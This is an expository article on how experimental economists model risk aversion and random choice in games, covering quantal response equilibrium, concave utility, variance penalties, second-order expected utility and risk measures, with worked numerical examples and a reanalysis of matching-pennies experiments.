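# Risk attitudes in experimental games: payoff variance, random choice and payoff-perturbation models

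## Payoffs, risk and random choice in games

Experimental economists study strategic behaviour by having people play small games for money. In many of these games, one action has the higher average payoff and another has the steadier payoff, and players often choose the steadier one more than standard theory predicts. This is usually interpreted as risk aversion, a preference for a steady payoff over a variable one with the same average. The same players' choices also look partly random, and the leading models of play account for this by adding an unobserved random term to each action's payoff. In some versions, the random term or the value of the action itself also depends on how risky the action is. "Risk-sensitive payoff perturbation" is a descriptive label for these versions, not a standard term. To judge whether the experiments support them, researchers must distinguish a preference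 for safety from random error, wrong beliefs and slow learning, which is hard because each can lead to the same choices.

### A game with a safe action

Suppose two players, Row and Column, choose at the same moment. Row picks Safe or Risky, Column picks Left or Right. A payoff matrix lists what each pair of choices pays, with Row's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5, 1 | 5, 0 |
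| Risky | 11, 0 | 0, 1 |

Safe gives Row a payoff of 5 whatever Column does. Risky gives Row 11 if Column plays Left and 0 if Column plays Right. If Column plays Left and Right half the time each, Risky's expected payoff (the probability-weighted average of its possible payoffs) is 5.5, which is 0.5 more than Safe's. Its payoff variance, the average squared distance from that mean, is 30.25. Its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 5.5. Safe has a variance of zero.

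The odds in this gamble depend on another person's decision rather than a coin toss, which economists call strategic uncertainty. Row's belief about Column therefore determines both the average payoff and the risk. If Row expects Left nine times in ten, Risky has a mean of 9.9 and a standard deviation of only 3.3.

The standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium in this game. Row prefers Risky against Left, Column responds to Risky with Right, Row then prefers Safe, and Column goes back to Left. In the only equilibrium, both players randomise, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent. Column plays Left with probability 5/11, about 45%, which makes Risky worth exactly 5, the same as Safe. Row plays Risky half the time, which makes Column indifferent. Oddly, Row's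 own payoffs don't affect this probability. If the 11 were raised to 50, Row would still play Risky half the time, while Column would play Left much less.

A Column player who plays each action with probability one half therefore deviates slightly from equilibrium, which gives a risk-neutral Row player a small reason to prefer Risky.

### Curved utility

Economists usually model risk aversion with a concave utility function, in which each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, use the form x^(1−r), where r is the coefficient of constant relative risk aversion (CRRA). At r = 0, utility equals money and the player is risk neutral. At r = 0.5, utility is the square root of money, so the player values Safe at √5, about 2.24, and Risky at half of √11, about 1.66, and prefers Safe.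 To this player, the gamble is worth the same as a certain 2.75, half its average payoff. Players prefer Safe once r exceeds about 0.12, because Risky's average payoff is only slightly higher than Safe's.

The CRRA form does not work for losses. CARA ("constant absolute risk aversion") utility, (1 − exp(−rx))/r, works for negative payoffs too, but its r is on a different scale from the CRRA r. In the example, the CARA ranking reverses at an r of about 0.033. Expressing payoffs in cents would change that value but not the CRRA one.

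Curvature alone does not change Row's predicted behaviour. When the payoffs in the matrix are replaced with their square roots, Row still plays Risky half the time in the mixed equilibrium, while Column shifts to playing Left about 67% of the time. Risk aversion alone is not enough to describe what people do in experiments, which *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (2024) gives as one reason for combining it with random choice.

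### Where the random term comes from

*Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) traces the idea to work in psychology by Thurstone in 1927 and Luce in 1959, which drew on experiments in which people compared two lights or two sounds. People seldom err when one light is much brighter, and come close to guessing when the two are nearly equal. In Luce's simplest rule, the probability of choosing an option is its share of the total stimulus. Applied to expected payoffs, the rule predicts that Row chooses Risky with probability 5.5/10.5, or 52%. The rule fails for negative payoffs, though. Adding 100 to every payoff also lowers the probability from 52% to 50.1%, although it changes nothing strategic and so should not matter.

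The logit rule avoids both problems. With π for expected payoff, it is

Pr(Risky) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(π_Risky − π_Safe))).

Here the precision λ measures how sharply choices follow payoff differences. At λ = 0 Row chooses each option with equal probability, and as λ grows Row approaches a perfect maximiser. With λ = 1 and a payoff difference of 0.5, a risk-neutral Row takes Risky about 62% of the time. Some papers report the noise parameter μ = 1/λ instead. Both values depend on the payoff units. Goeree and colleagues point out in the 2002 paper that μ is a hundred times larger with payoffs in pennies than with payoffs in dollars.

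The formula can be derived by adding a random term ε/λ, called a payoff perturbation, to each action's expected payoff. Row chooses Risky if π_Risky + ε_Risky/λ is larger than π_Safe + ε_Safe/λ, and Safe otherwise. If the two ε terms are independent draws from the same extreme-value distribution, a lopsided bell curve, this gives the logit formula exactly. Normal draws give the probit rule, which has much the same S shape.

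Game theorists first used random payoff terms to justify mixed equilibria, which looked fragile because an indifferent player has no reason to stick to the required odds. In 1973, John Harsanyi supposed that each player's payoffs fluctuate a little in ways that only that player observes. Each player then has a definite best action, but an opponent who cannot see the fluctuations faces what amounts to a random choice. As the fluctuations shrink to zero, the frequencies of play approach the mixed equilibrium. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) places this work between the early theory of mixed strategies and the models experimenters now use, in which the perturbations do not shrink to zero.

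McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, took that last step. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), players choose better actions more often but not always, and their beliefs match the resulting choice frequencies. The equilibrium is a fixed point, meaning that the choice probabilities lead players to choose with those same probabilities. Suppose both players in the example have a precision of 1. If Row took Risky 62% of the time, Column would play Left only 44% of the time. Risky would then be worth less than Safe, so Row would not keep taking it 62% of the time. In equilibrium, Row takes Risky about 55% of the time and Column plays Left about 47% of the time. Against 47% Left, Risky is worth 5.21, so under the logit rule Row takes it 55% of the time. Against 55% Risky, the same rule gives 47% Left. As precision rises without limit, QRE approaches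 Nash equilibrium.

Researchers can interpret ε as a player's mistake in perceiving payoffs or as a real preference that they do not observe. For the second interpretation, Goeree and colleagues (2005) list differences in risk aversion, envy and altruism among the possibilities. The random term may therefore already include some of the risk attitudes that a researcher would like to measure separately.

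### The one-half line

Hold Column at half and half, and compare a risk-neutral Row with a square-root Row at several precisions:

| Precision | Risk-neutral Row takes Risky | Square-root Row takes Risky |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 47% |
| 1 | 62% | 36% |
| 5 | 92% | 5% |

More noise moves both columns of figures towards 50%, and neither one crosses it. Risk aversion does cross it, because it reverses which action is better in Row's own eyes. This contrast organises most of the evidence on the subject. Between two actions, a risk-neutral player with symmetric noise should choose the one with the higher expected payoff at least half the time. Frequencies on the wrong side of one half need some other explanation, and risk aversion is an obvious candidate. (When both players' choices are in play the argument takes an extra step, which the matching-pennies experiments exploit.)

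The exact figure of 36% is less reliable than the finding that the square-root Row takes Risky less than half the time. Taking square roots shrinks the payoff scale, so a precision of 1 no longer means the same amount of noise. For this reason, the 2002 paper by Goeree and colleagues rescales utility so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. If we rescale the example this way and keep the risk-neutral figure at 62%, the square-root Row takes Risky only 13% of the time, also less than half. Anyone who estimates risk aversion and precision together has to set the scale first, or part of what looks like a change in noise will really be curvature in the utility function.

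This argument depends on the noise being symmetric. Suppose the term added to Safe is +1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise, with nothing added to Risky. The average perturbation is zero, yet a risk-neutral Row now picks Safe 90% of the time. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok used constructions of this kind to argue that QRE, in its most general form, can fit any behaviour. Goeree and colleagues reply in their 2018 primer that applied work nearly always assumes independent and identically distributed perturbations, and under that assumption equal payoffs must give equal probabilities. With two actions, the one-half rule needs only the weaker condition that neither perturbation is more likely than the other to be the larger. Normal perturbations with mean zero meet that condition even if one has a far wider spread.

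With three actions, players can choose a worse action more often than a better one. In their 2005 paper, Goeree and colleagues consider actions with payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 and independent normal perturbations. The perturbation has a variance of 10 for the first action and 0.01 for the others. The middle action is almost never chosen, while the worst is sometimes chosen because its perturbation is large enough to lift it above the best. They report that the worst action is chosen about half the time, but direct calculation gives roughly a quarter, still far more often than the middle action. A high-variance perturbation can therefore make a poor action popular even if no player likes risk. Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people behave this way.

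### What else can look like risk aversion

Crossing the line does not prove risk aversion either, because the one-half rule assumes that Row knows Column's odds, cares only about Row's own money, and has finished learning.

Slow learning is a problem when people have to discover payoffs by trying things. Suppose Row does not know the matrix, tries Risky once, gets 0 and avoids it from then on. Row never finds out that the result was just bad luck, whereas further tries would correct an overly favourable first impression. Denrell showed in *Adaptive learning and risk taking* (2007) that even a risk-neutral person who follows an optimal learning policy may come to prefer a sure thing to a gamble with the same mean. In two experiments on repeated choices whose odds drift over time, however, Biele, Erev and Ert found that the typical participant did not learn to become risk averse (*Learning,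 risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*). The mechanism should also be weaker in games where players see the matrix and learn afterwards what the opponent did, since Row can then work out what Risky would have paid without playing it.

Concern for the other player's payoff can also make Row lean towards Safe. Suppose Row is not risk-averse but dislikes inequality, and counts each unit of difference between the two payoffs, in either direction, as a loss of 0.4. Safe is then worth 3.2 on average and Risky 3.1, largely because of the 11-to-0 outcome.

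Wrong beliefs are probably the most awkward of the three. A risk-neutral Row who thinks Column plays Left 40% of the time, when the true rate is 50%, values Risky at 4.4 and, at a precision of 1, chooses it 35% of the time. The square-root player with correct beliefs chooses it 36% of the time, and no realistic amount of choice data from this one game would separate the two. Beliefs can also be noisy without being wrong on average. *Stochastic Equilibria* (Friedman, 2022) presents noisy belief equilibrium, in which all the randomness is in the beliefs and players respond perfectly to whatever belief they hold.

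One solution is to ask people what they expect. Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, had subjects state their beliefs about opponents several times for the same game, with no feedback in between. Stated beliefs varied by more than 20 percentage points on average for the same person and game, and were also biased among subjects in one of the two roles. The researchers could then apply the one-half rule directly to each subject's choices and stated beliefs. In one game, the first player's two actions paid 80 or 0 and 20 or 0, so a risk-neutral player should switch to the first action once its chance of paying off passes 20%. Subjects chose it more than half the time only when their stated belief passed 35%. Between 20% and 35%, they mostly chose the action with the lower expected payoff given their own stated beliefs, which symmetric noise around expected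 payoffs cannot explain. Concave utility can explain this pattern. In the CRRA form, a switch at 35% corresponds to an r of about 0.55, close to square-root utility.

Ward (2019), in *Essays in Experimental Economics*, called this risk aversion in an earlier account written with Friedman. The later paper avoids the term. Its payoffs were percentage points of probability of winning a prize, and someone who maximises expected utility should be risk neutral over those, however much they dislike risk in money.

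## Ways of building risk into payoff-perturbation models

Risk can enter a logit model through the value Row attaches to an action or through the spread of the random term added to that value. In a two-way choice with symmetric noise, only a change in value can move the probability of choosing Risky from one side of one-half to the other. Most proposals change the value, but they differ in how often they predict Row will take Risky and in whether Row needs a random term to mix. The calculations below use the same game as before, in which Safe pays Row 5 and Risky pays 11 or 0. Column plays Left and Right with equal probability, except where the calculation includes Column's response.

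### Concave utility inside the logit rule

The simplest change is to put utility where money was:

Pr(Risky) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(E[u(Risky)] − u(Safe)))).

The equilibrium version of this rule is the risk-averse QRE, which Goeree, Holt and Palfrey used with CRRA utility in 2002. With square-root utility and a precision of 1, it gives the 36% calculated earlier.

An awkward side effect of this rule is that adding the same amount to every payoff can make predicted play noisier, even for a player with CARA utility, whose ranking of gambles by definition doesn't depend on wealth. This happens because the precision λ now multiplies differences in utility, which shrink where the utility curve is flatter. Suppose Row has CARA utility with r = 0.1. Row's certainty equivalent for Risky, the sure amount worth as much as the gamble, is 4.06, so Safe is better by 0.94. If the experimenter adds 10 to every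 payoff, all of Row's certainty equivalents rise by exactly 10, and Safe is still better by 0.94. But the probability of Risky under the formula rises from 35% to 45%.

In *Narrow Bracketing and Risk in Games*, Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2025) avoid this by applying the logit rule to certainty equivalents. An action's probability is then proportional to exp(λ × certainty equivalent), and Row takes Risky 28% of the time with or without the extra 10.

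They derive the rule from a condition they call narrow bracketing. When Row plays two unrelated games at once and collects the sum of the payoffs, the model's predictions for the pair must include playing each game as if it were the only one. The certainty-equivalent rule meets this condition because CARA certainty equivalents of independent gambles add up and the exponential turns sums into products. Sandomirskiy and colleagues prove that a logit rule over transformed payoffs can meet it only if players are risk neutral. Experimenters assume something like narrow bracketing whenever they ignore what subjects own or do outside the laboratory.

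A player with CARA utility is risk-averse about every gamble or about none. To model people who avoid some gambles and seek others, the same paper applies a logit rule to a weighted combination of each action's worst, average and best payoffs. With a weight of 0.2 on the worst payoff and 0.8 on the average, Risky is worth 4.4, and Row chooses it 35% of the time at a precision of 1.

Sandomirskiy and colleagues also prove that, under narrow bracketing and some weak conditions, players must be acting on expected payoffs alone if their behaviour never responds to bonuses that depend only on the opponent's action. This suggests a test. Suppose Row gets a bonus of 11 whenever Column plays Right, whatever Row does. Safe now pays 5 or 16, and Risky pays 11 for certain. The difference in expected payoff is still 0.5, so a risk-neutral logit player still takes Risky 62% of the time. But any risk-averse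 player should now favour Risky, because its payoff is certain and its mean is still higher.

### A penalty on variance

Slumbers, Mguni and colleagues (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems*, subtract a multiple of the variance from the expected payoff:

value = expected payoff − γ × variance.

They wrote for artificial agents such as self-driving cars, not to describe laboratory subjects. In their opening example, two cars are stuck behind slow tractors. A car gets 5 if both stay in lane, 20 if it alone overtakes, and −50 if both overtake. If the other car overtakes 1% of the time, overtaking still averages close to 20, but its variance is about 48, against 0.32 for staying. Using their rounded figures, staying is better once γ exceeds 0.32.

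How the formula treats mixing is important. Slumbers and colleagues average over the player's own randomising first, and only then measure how much the result varies with the opponent's action. If Row plays Risky with probability p, Row's average payoff is 5 + 6p against Left and 5 − 5p against Right. The mean of these is 5 + 0.5p and the variance is 30.25p², so Row maximises

5 + 0.5p − 30.25γp².

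At γ = 0.05 the best p is about 17%. Row mixes on purpose, since there is no random term here. The gain in expected payoff grows in proportion to p and the penalty grows with p squared, so choosing a gamble with the higher mean with a small enough probability is always better than never choosing it.

A known flaw of variance penalties is that they count unexpectedly high payoffs as risk. If Risky paid 11 or 5, it could never pay less than Safe, but a player with γ = 0.5 would still choose it only a third of the time.

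### Second-order expected utility

Beggs (2021), in *Games with Second-Order Expected Utility*, keeps the hedging and removes that flaw. If Row plays action i with probability pᵢ, Column plays j with probability qⱼ, and the pair pays Row aᵢⱼ, Row maximises

Σⱼ qⱼ U(Σᵢ pᵢ aᵢⱼ).

The inner sum is Row's average payoff against each of Column's actions. The concave function U applies to this average, so Row is averse to risk from Column's choice of action but not to risk from Row's own randomising.

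With square-root U, Row's objective in the example is ½√(5 + 6p) + ½√(5 − 5p). Setting the derivative to zero gives 36(5 − 5p) = 25(5 + 6p), so p = 1/6. Row's average payoff is then 6 if Column plays Left and 4.17 if Column plays Right. Without noise, an ordinary square-root player never takes Risky, while a risk-neutral player always does.

The hedging also changes the equilibrium. In the standard mixed equilibrium, Row plays Risky half the time whether the prize for Risky is 11 or 50. If both players instead have square-root second-order utility, Row plays Risky about 46% of the time and Column plays Left 58% of the time when the prize is 11. When the prize is 50, Row plays Risky 60% of the time and Column plays Left 31% of the time. Experimenters call this change an own-payoff effect, because Row responds to Row's own payoff where the standard mixed equilibrium predicts no response. Risk-neutral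 QRE can also produce this effect, but only with noise.

The effect of a higher prize for Risky depends on how risk-averse Row is. Beggs shows that it makes Row choose Risky more often if relative risk aversion (r, in the CRRA form) is between 0 and 1. A more risk-averse player may instead shift probability from Risky to Safe, because with a bigger prize, a smaller probability of Risky gives the same protection against Left.

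Beggs applies the same idea to probability matching, an old puzzle in psychology. If a light shows blue 60% of the time and green 40%, someone who wants as many correct guesses as possible should always guess blue, but many subjects guess blue about 60% of the time. If U is logarithmic, guessing blue 60% of the time is the best policy. If U is a square root, the best policy is to guess blue 69% of the time. Other theories, including Luce's rule, can also produce matching, so matching is only weak evidence for hedging.

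### A preference for randomising

Hedging is one reason to mix deliberately. Allen and Rehbeck (2021), in *A Generalization of Quantal Response Equilibrium via Perturbed Utility*, study players who simply like to randomise. In their perturbed utility games, a player chooses probabilities to maximise

Σⱼ pⱼUⱼ + D(p),

where Uⱼ is the value of action j and D is a concave function that rewards spreading probability across actions. D takes the place of the random shock in QRE. If D is μ times the entropy, −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, the best choice is exactly the logit rule with precision 1/μ.

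In the example with μ = 1, a risk-neutral Row maximises 5 + 0.5p − p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The best p is 62%, as in the ordinary logit rule, and the objective there is 5.97, compared with 5.5 for always taking Risky. In a model of errors, the 38% of choices that go to Safe are mistakes, whereas here they are what Row wants. Allen and Rehbeck point out that anyone judging whether players are well off has to decide which interpretation is right. Choice frequencies from a QRE cannot show this, because every QRE is also a Nash equilibrium of some perturbed utility game. As outside support, Allen and Rehbeck cite a finding by Agranov and colleagues that people who randomise in individual decisions also randomise in games.

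Unlike hedging, this taste for randomising does not require any uncertainty about the opponent. If Column is certain to play Left, the second-order player has nothing to hedge against and always takes Risky, but the entropy player still takes Safe about once in 400 tries. *Efficient Decentralized Learning of Generalized Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) defines its equilibrium by having each player maximise a smoothed expected utility of this type.

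### Risk measures with bounded rationality

*Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, by Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, combines aversion to the opponent's randomness with an entropy term. It uses a convex risk measure, a tool from mathematical finance that turns an uncertain payoff X into a number ρ(X), which the player wants to keep low. Higher payoffs never raise ρ(X), a guaranteed bonus of m lowers it by m, and blending two uncertain payoffs never gives more risk than the average of their risks.

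A theorem from that field says that every such measure has the form

ρ(X) = max over p of { E_p[−X] − D(p, π) }.

Row imagines an adversary who replaces Column's true odds π with worse odds p, but faces a penalty D that grows as p moves away from π. (This D is unrelated to the reward for randomising above.) In the entropic case, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of odds, a standard measure of how far apart they are, divided by τ. Then ρ is minus the CARA certainty equivalent with r = τ. A larger τ lowers the penalty for a given distortion and makes Row more risk-averse. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026), a follow-up on learning algorithms, keeps this parameter.

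At τ = 0.1, the adversary cuts the chance of Left from 50% to 25%, which lowers Risky's average to 2.75. Adding the adversary's penalty of 1.31 gives 4.06, the certainty equivalent found earlier. A risk-neutral Row who believed Left had a 37% chance would also value Risky at 4.06. The difficulty of separating risk aversion from pessimistic beliefs therefore follows from the mathematics of these measures.

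The measure can be applied in two ways when Row mixes. The action-by-action version measures the risk of Safe and Risky separately and then averages the results. With an entropy term of weight 1, this is again the logit rule over CARA certainty equivalents, and Row takes Risky 28% of the time. The aggregate version, like the variance penalty, averages Row's payoffs over Row's own mixing before measuring the risk. Without the entropy term, this is second-order expected utility with a CARA function for U, and Row takes Risky 17% of the time. Adding the entropy term raises this to 36%.

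Mazumdar and colleagues call the aggregate version the more conservative of the two. This is confusing, at least for Row's choice here, because the aggregate version puts more weight on Risky. The blending condition also ensures that it never assigns more risk to a mixture than the action-by-action version does.

They are mainly interested in computation rather than psychology. They show that if the entropy terms are large enough relative to the players' risk aversion, simple learning algorithms can find an equilibrium whatever the game's payoffs. Separately, they use data from earlier experiments to examine how well the model fits people's choices.

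### Risk in the spread of the random term

The remaining construction leaves values alone and makes choice noisier when the gamble is riskier. One simple form divides the payoff gap by a standard deviation:

Pr(Risky) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(π_Risky − π_Safe)/σ)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two payoffs, which is 5.5 in the example because Safe is constant. The gap of 0.5 shrinks to 0.09, and at a precision of 1 Row takes Risky 52% of the time instead of 62%. At a precision of 5 the figure is 61% instead of 92%. It never falls below half, because dividing by a positive number cannot change the sign of the gap. (Contextual utility, a rule from research on individual choice, divides by the range of possible utilities instead.)

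This differs most clearly from real risk aversion when the gamble is the worse option. For example, if Safe pays 6, Risky's mean is 0.5 lower.

| Rule, at precision 1 | Risky taken when Safe pays 5 | Risky taken when Safe pays 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoffs | 62% | 38% |
| Square-root utility | 36% | 31% |
| Gap divided by σ | 52% | 48% |

Square-root utility lowers the frequency of Risky in both columns. The wider spread lowers it when Risky has the higher mean and raises it when Risky has the lower mean. If an experiment includes only gambles with the higher mean, researchers could easily mistake one effect for the other, especially if subjects still choose Risky more than half the time.

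Allen and Rehbeck provide a formal setting for this rule by letting the weight on entropy depend on how opponents play. In 2021, they knew of no earlier study of a logit response with that feature. Setting the weight to σ/λ gives the formula above when σ is positive.

Their framework also allows a different weight for each action, and then the one-half rule can fail even with two actions. With a weight of 5.5 on Risky's entropy term, −p ln p, and none on Safe's, Row takes Risky only 40% of the time, despite its higher mean. This happens because −p ln p peaks at a probability of 37%, not 50%, so a player who cared only about that term would take Risky 37% of the time. In random-shock terms, this corresponds to asymmetric noise, which the one-half rule excludes.

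With three or more actions, symmetric shocks do not guarantee the rule either. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (Gui and Taşkesen, 2025) sets out QRE with any joint distribution of shocks, so each action can have its own spread and the shocks can be correlated. With two actions, only the difference between the shocks matters, but with three, an action is chosen only if its payoff plus shock is higher than the best of the others, and a wide spread helps with that. This is why the worst action was chosen more often than the middle one in the earlier example with payoffs of 1, 2 and 3.

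If the spread of the shocks grows with risk, the error favours risky actions, which is the opposite of what experimenters usually want to explain. If the shocks are independent, a sure payoff without a shock cannot be chosen more often than a gamble with a higher mean, because the gamble beats the sure payoff at least half the time, whatever the third action's shock is.

Shocks that move together can reverse the bias. Suppose Row chooses between a sure 5 and two gambles with means of 5.5 and 5.6, both subject to the same normal shock with a standard deviation of 5.5. The 5.6 gamble is always better than the 5.5 gamble, so Row never takes the 5.5 gamble but takes the sure 5 about 46% of the time. Row can therefore choose a sure action more often than a gamble with a higher mean even though nobody in the model dislikes risk. Whether the theory is still testable with such shocks depends on what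 else the researcher assumes about them.

### Risk from a player's own randomising

The variance penalty, second-order utility and the aggregate risk measure all average out Row's own randomising before applying any aversion to risk. One psychological defence of this, suggested by Beggs, is that players know the odds they choose but have to judge their opponents' odds, and may feel less confident about those. He cites Tversky and Fox, who found that baseball fans would rather bet on baseball games than on chance events with similar probabilities.

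This assumption is strong, though. When the square-root player puts 1/6 on Risky, a single play pays 5 with probability 5/6, and 11 or 0 with probability 1/12 each. It never pays the averages of 6 or 4.17. Ordinary square-root utility values that lottery at 2.14, less than the 2.24 from playing Safe, while second-order utility values it at 2.25. The player has to be neutral toward risk from their own randomization but averse to an equally large risk from Column's choice.

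The other reason is mathematical. Suppose the variance penalty covers all the variation in Row's payoff, including the part from Row's own mixing. Row's objective becomes

5 + 0.5p − γ(30.5p − 0.25p²).

The p² term now has a positive sign, so the curve bends upwards and its highest point is always at one end. If γ is about 0.0165, Safe and Risky are tied at 5, and an even mixture is worth 4.999. This small loss is enough to make Row unwilling to mix. As Column plays Left more often, Row jumps from always playing Safe to always playing Risky. The game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, so it now has no Nash equilibrium.

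*Equilibrium without Independence* (Crawford, 1990) first showed this in a two-by-two game where one player's loss is the other's gain. *When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers* (Fiat and Papadimitriou, 2010) proved that almost no games have a mixed equilibrium if players are averse to all the variation in their payoffs. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences, such as equal stakes in two cells of the matrix. When payoffs are drawn at random, only about 63% of games have an equilibrium in definite choices.

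If the risk penalty ignores a player's own randomising, mixing is no longer penalised and equilibrium is restored. Slumbers and colleagues and Mazumdar and colleagues both prove that the equilibria they define always exist. For second-order utility, Beggs proves that an equilibrium exists when U is concave. When U is convex, players prefer definite choices to mixing, and there may again be no equilibrium.

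Adding noise can also ensure that an equilibrium exists. In a logit model, Row's frequencies change smoothly as Column's do, so an equilibrium does not require Row to want to mix. Sandomirskiy and colleagues accordingly find that the logit version of their model has an equilibrium in every game, while the version without noise can lack one when players consider only the worst outcome.

Crawford proposed a third solution, which he called equilibrium in beliefs. Each player may make a definite choice, and the probabilities describe only what the other player expects. In the example with γ = 0.05, Row thinks Column plays Left with probability 59%, which makes always-Safe and always-Risky equally good for Row. Column thinks Row is equally likely to choose either. Each player's beliefs are consistent with what the other is willing to do.

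It is unclear whether people like randomising their own choices, dislike it or are indifferent to it. Crawford reviewed experiments on individual choice, including one in which Coombs and Huang asked people to rank two lotteries and a random mixture of them. About 45% of the rankings were inconsistent with indifference to randomising as such. Of these, 59% fitted a preference for mixing and 41% an aversion to it. Later experiments found a similarly even split.

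## The matching-pennies experiments

Much of the evidence for combining risk aversion with random choice comes from variants of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Like the game in the earlier examples, these games have only a mixed equilibrium, which predicts how often each player should choose each action. The central study, by Goeree and colleagues, appeared as a working paper in 2002 and as a journal article in 2003. They reanalysed two earlier sets of experiments and added a new game in which risk-neutral players with symmetric noise could not produce the choices expected of risk-averse players.

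### Own-payoff effects

The older of the two data sets comes from Ochs (1995), in *Games with unique, mixed strategy equilibria*. Subjects played this game, with Row's payoff listed first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | X, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The experiment had three versions, with X set to 1, 4 and 9. Sixteen people played each version, keeping the same role for 56 to 64 rounds and meeting a randomly chosen opponent in each round. They earned lottery tickets for a cash prize, a method meant to make them risk neutral.

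Column's payoffs are the same in every version, so in the mixed equilibrium Row plays Up half the time whatever X is. In that equilibrium, Column plays Left 50% of the time when X is 1, 20% when it is 4 and 10% when it is 9.

Row players in the experiments responded to their own payoff, a pattern called an own-payoff effect. They chose Up about half the time when X was 1, 54% of the time when it was 4 and 60% when it was 9. Column players shifted in the predicted direction, but by less than predicted. They played Left 34% of the time when X was 4 and 26% when it was 9.

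QRE predicts the direction of the effect even if everyone is risk neutral. When X is 9, Up is far better for Row than Down unless Column plays Right most of the time. A Column player who chooses noisily plays Right that often only if Right pays clearly more than Left, which requires Row to play Up more than half the time. As X rises, Column must play Right more often, so Row must also play Up more often.

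When Beggs fitted a risk-neutral QRE to the versions with X at 4 and 9, it overstated the effect, predicting Up 62% and 65% of the time, compared with the observed 54% and 60%. The model fits poorly because no single level of precision can match both roles' choices. With X at 9 and Column playing Left 26% of the time, Up was worth about 2.3 to Row and Down about 0.7. If we set each player's largest payoff to 1, because the two roles' tickets were for different prizes, Row gained 0.18 by choosing the better action and Column gained 0.19. Despite these nearly equal incentives, Row players took the better action 60% of the time and Column players 74%.

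Concave utility reduces Row's incentive to choose Up without changing Column's incentives, because Column's payoffs are always 0 or 1. With a CRRA coefficient of 0.42, Row values a payoff of 9 at only 3.6 times a payoff of 1. The expected utility of Up is then 0.92 and that of Down is 0.74, a much smaller advantage for Up than under linear utility.

The evidence for an own-payoff effect in the version with X at 4 is weaker than the average suggests. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, refitted QRE to that version in blocks of rounds. Row players chose Up 53%, 57% and 61% of the time in the first three blocks but only 46% in the last. A risk-neutral QRE of this game can't have Row playing Up less than half the time, so the best fit for the last block was the Nash equilibrium. Each value of X was also tested on only one group of 16 people, so differences between the groups could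 explain some of the gap between 54% and 60%.

### Multiplying payoffs by four

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber published a larger set of experiments in 2000, using groups of 12 people at Caltech. Their game A has the same structure as the version with X at 9. Row gets 90 cents for Up against Left and 10 cents for Down against Right, and Column gets 10 cents in the other two cells. Game B multiplies Column's payoffs by four, and game C multiplies both players' payoffs by four. Game D is game A with the 90-cent payoff reduced to 40 cents.

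The table compares observed play with the Nash prediction and with Beggs's fitted values. Each cell gives the percentage of Up, then the percentage of Left. Beggs estimated one set of parameters for the first two rows and another for the last four.

| Game | Nash | Observed | Risk-neutral QRE | Risk-averse QRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ochs, X = 9 | 50, 10 | 60, 26 | 65, 27 | 59, 26 |
| Ochs, X = 4 | 50, 20 | 54, 34 | 62, 31 | 56, 33 |
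| A | 50, 10 | 64, 24 | 72, 12 | 65, 26 |
| B | 50, 10 | 63, 24 | 56, 11 | 57, 24 |
| C | 50, 10 | 59, 26 | 56, 10 | 58, 23 |
| D | 50, 20 | 55, 33 | 64, 23 | 59, 35 |

The own-payoff effect also appears between games D and A, but only two groups played game D, and their choices differed widely. One group chose Up 46% of the time. The other chose it 64% of the time, the same as the average for game A.

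McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber expected larger payoffs to change behaviour. In a logit model with fixed precision, quadrupling a player's payoffs has the same effect as quadrupling their precision. If Column's payoffs quadruple, Row therefore needs to play Up only slightly more than half the time to keep Column playing Right. The risk-neutral model predicts that the frequency of Up will fall from 72% in game A to 56% in game B, but the observed frequency hardly changed.

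Quadrupling Row's payoffs as well had no clear effect either. At the frequencies people played, Up earned Row about 14 cents more than Down in game B and about 63 cents more in game C, but Row players chose Up slightly less often in game C.

Goeree and colleagues argue that risk aversion explains this lack of response. With r at 0.43, four times as much money gives only 2.2 times as much utility, so incentives grow by less than the payoffs do. Risk aversion also changes how often Column must play Left for Row to be indifferent in games B and C, from 10% of the time for a risk-neutral Row to 22% for a Row with r at 0.43. Column players chose Left 24% and 26% of the time, so a risk-averse Row would have been close to indifferent in both games, and higher payoffs would not have changed Row's behaviour much.

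The fitted values support a narrower version of this argument. The risk-neutral model also predicts steady behaviour by Row between games B and C, but only because it predicts that Column plays Left about 10% of the time, which is far too low. Adding risk aversion corrects Column's predicted frequency. It also reduces the predicted fall in Up between games A and B from 16 percentage points to about 7, but the observed fall was only about 1 point, so part of the scale problem remains.

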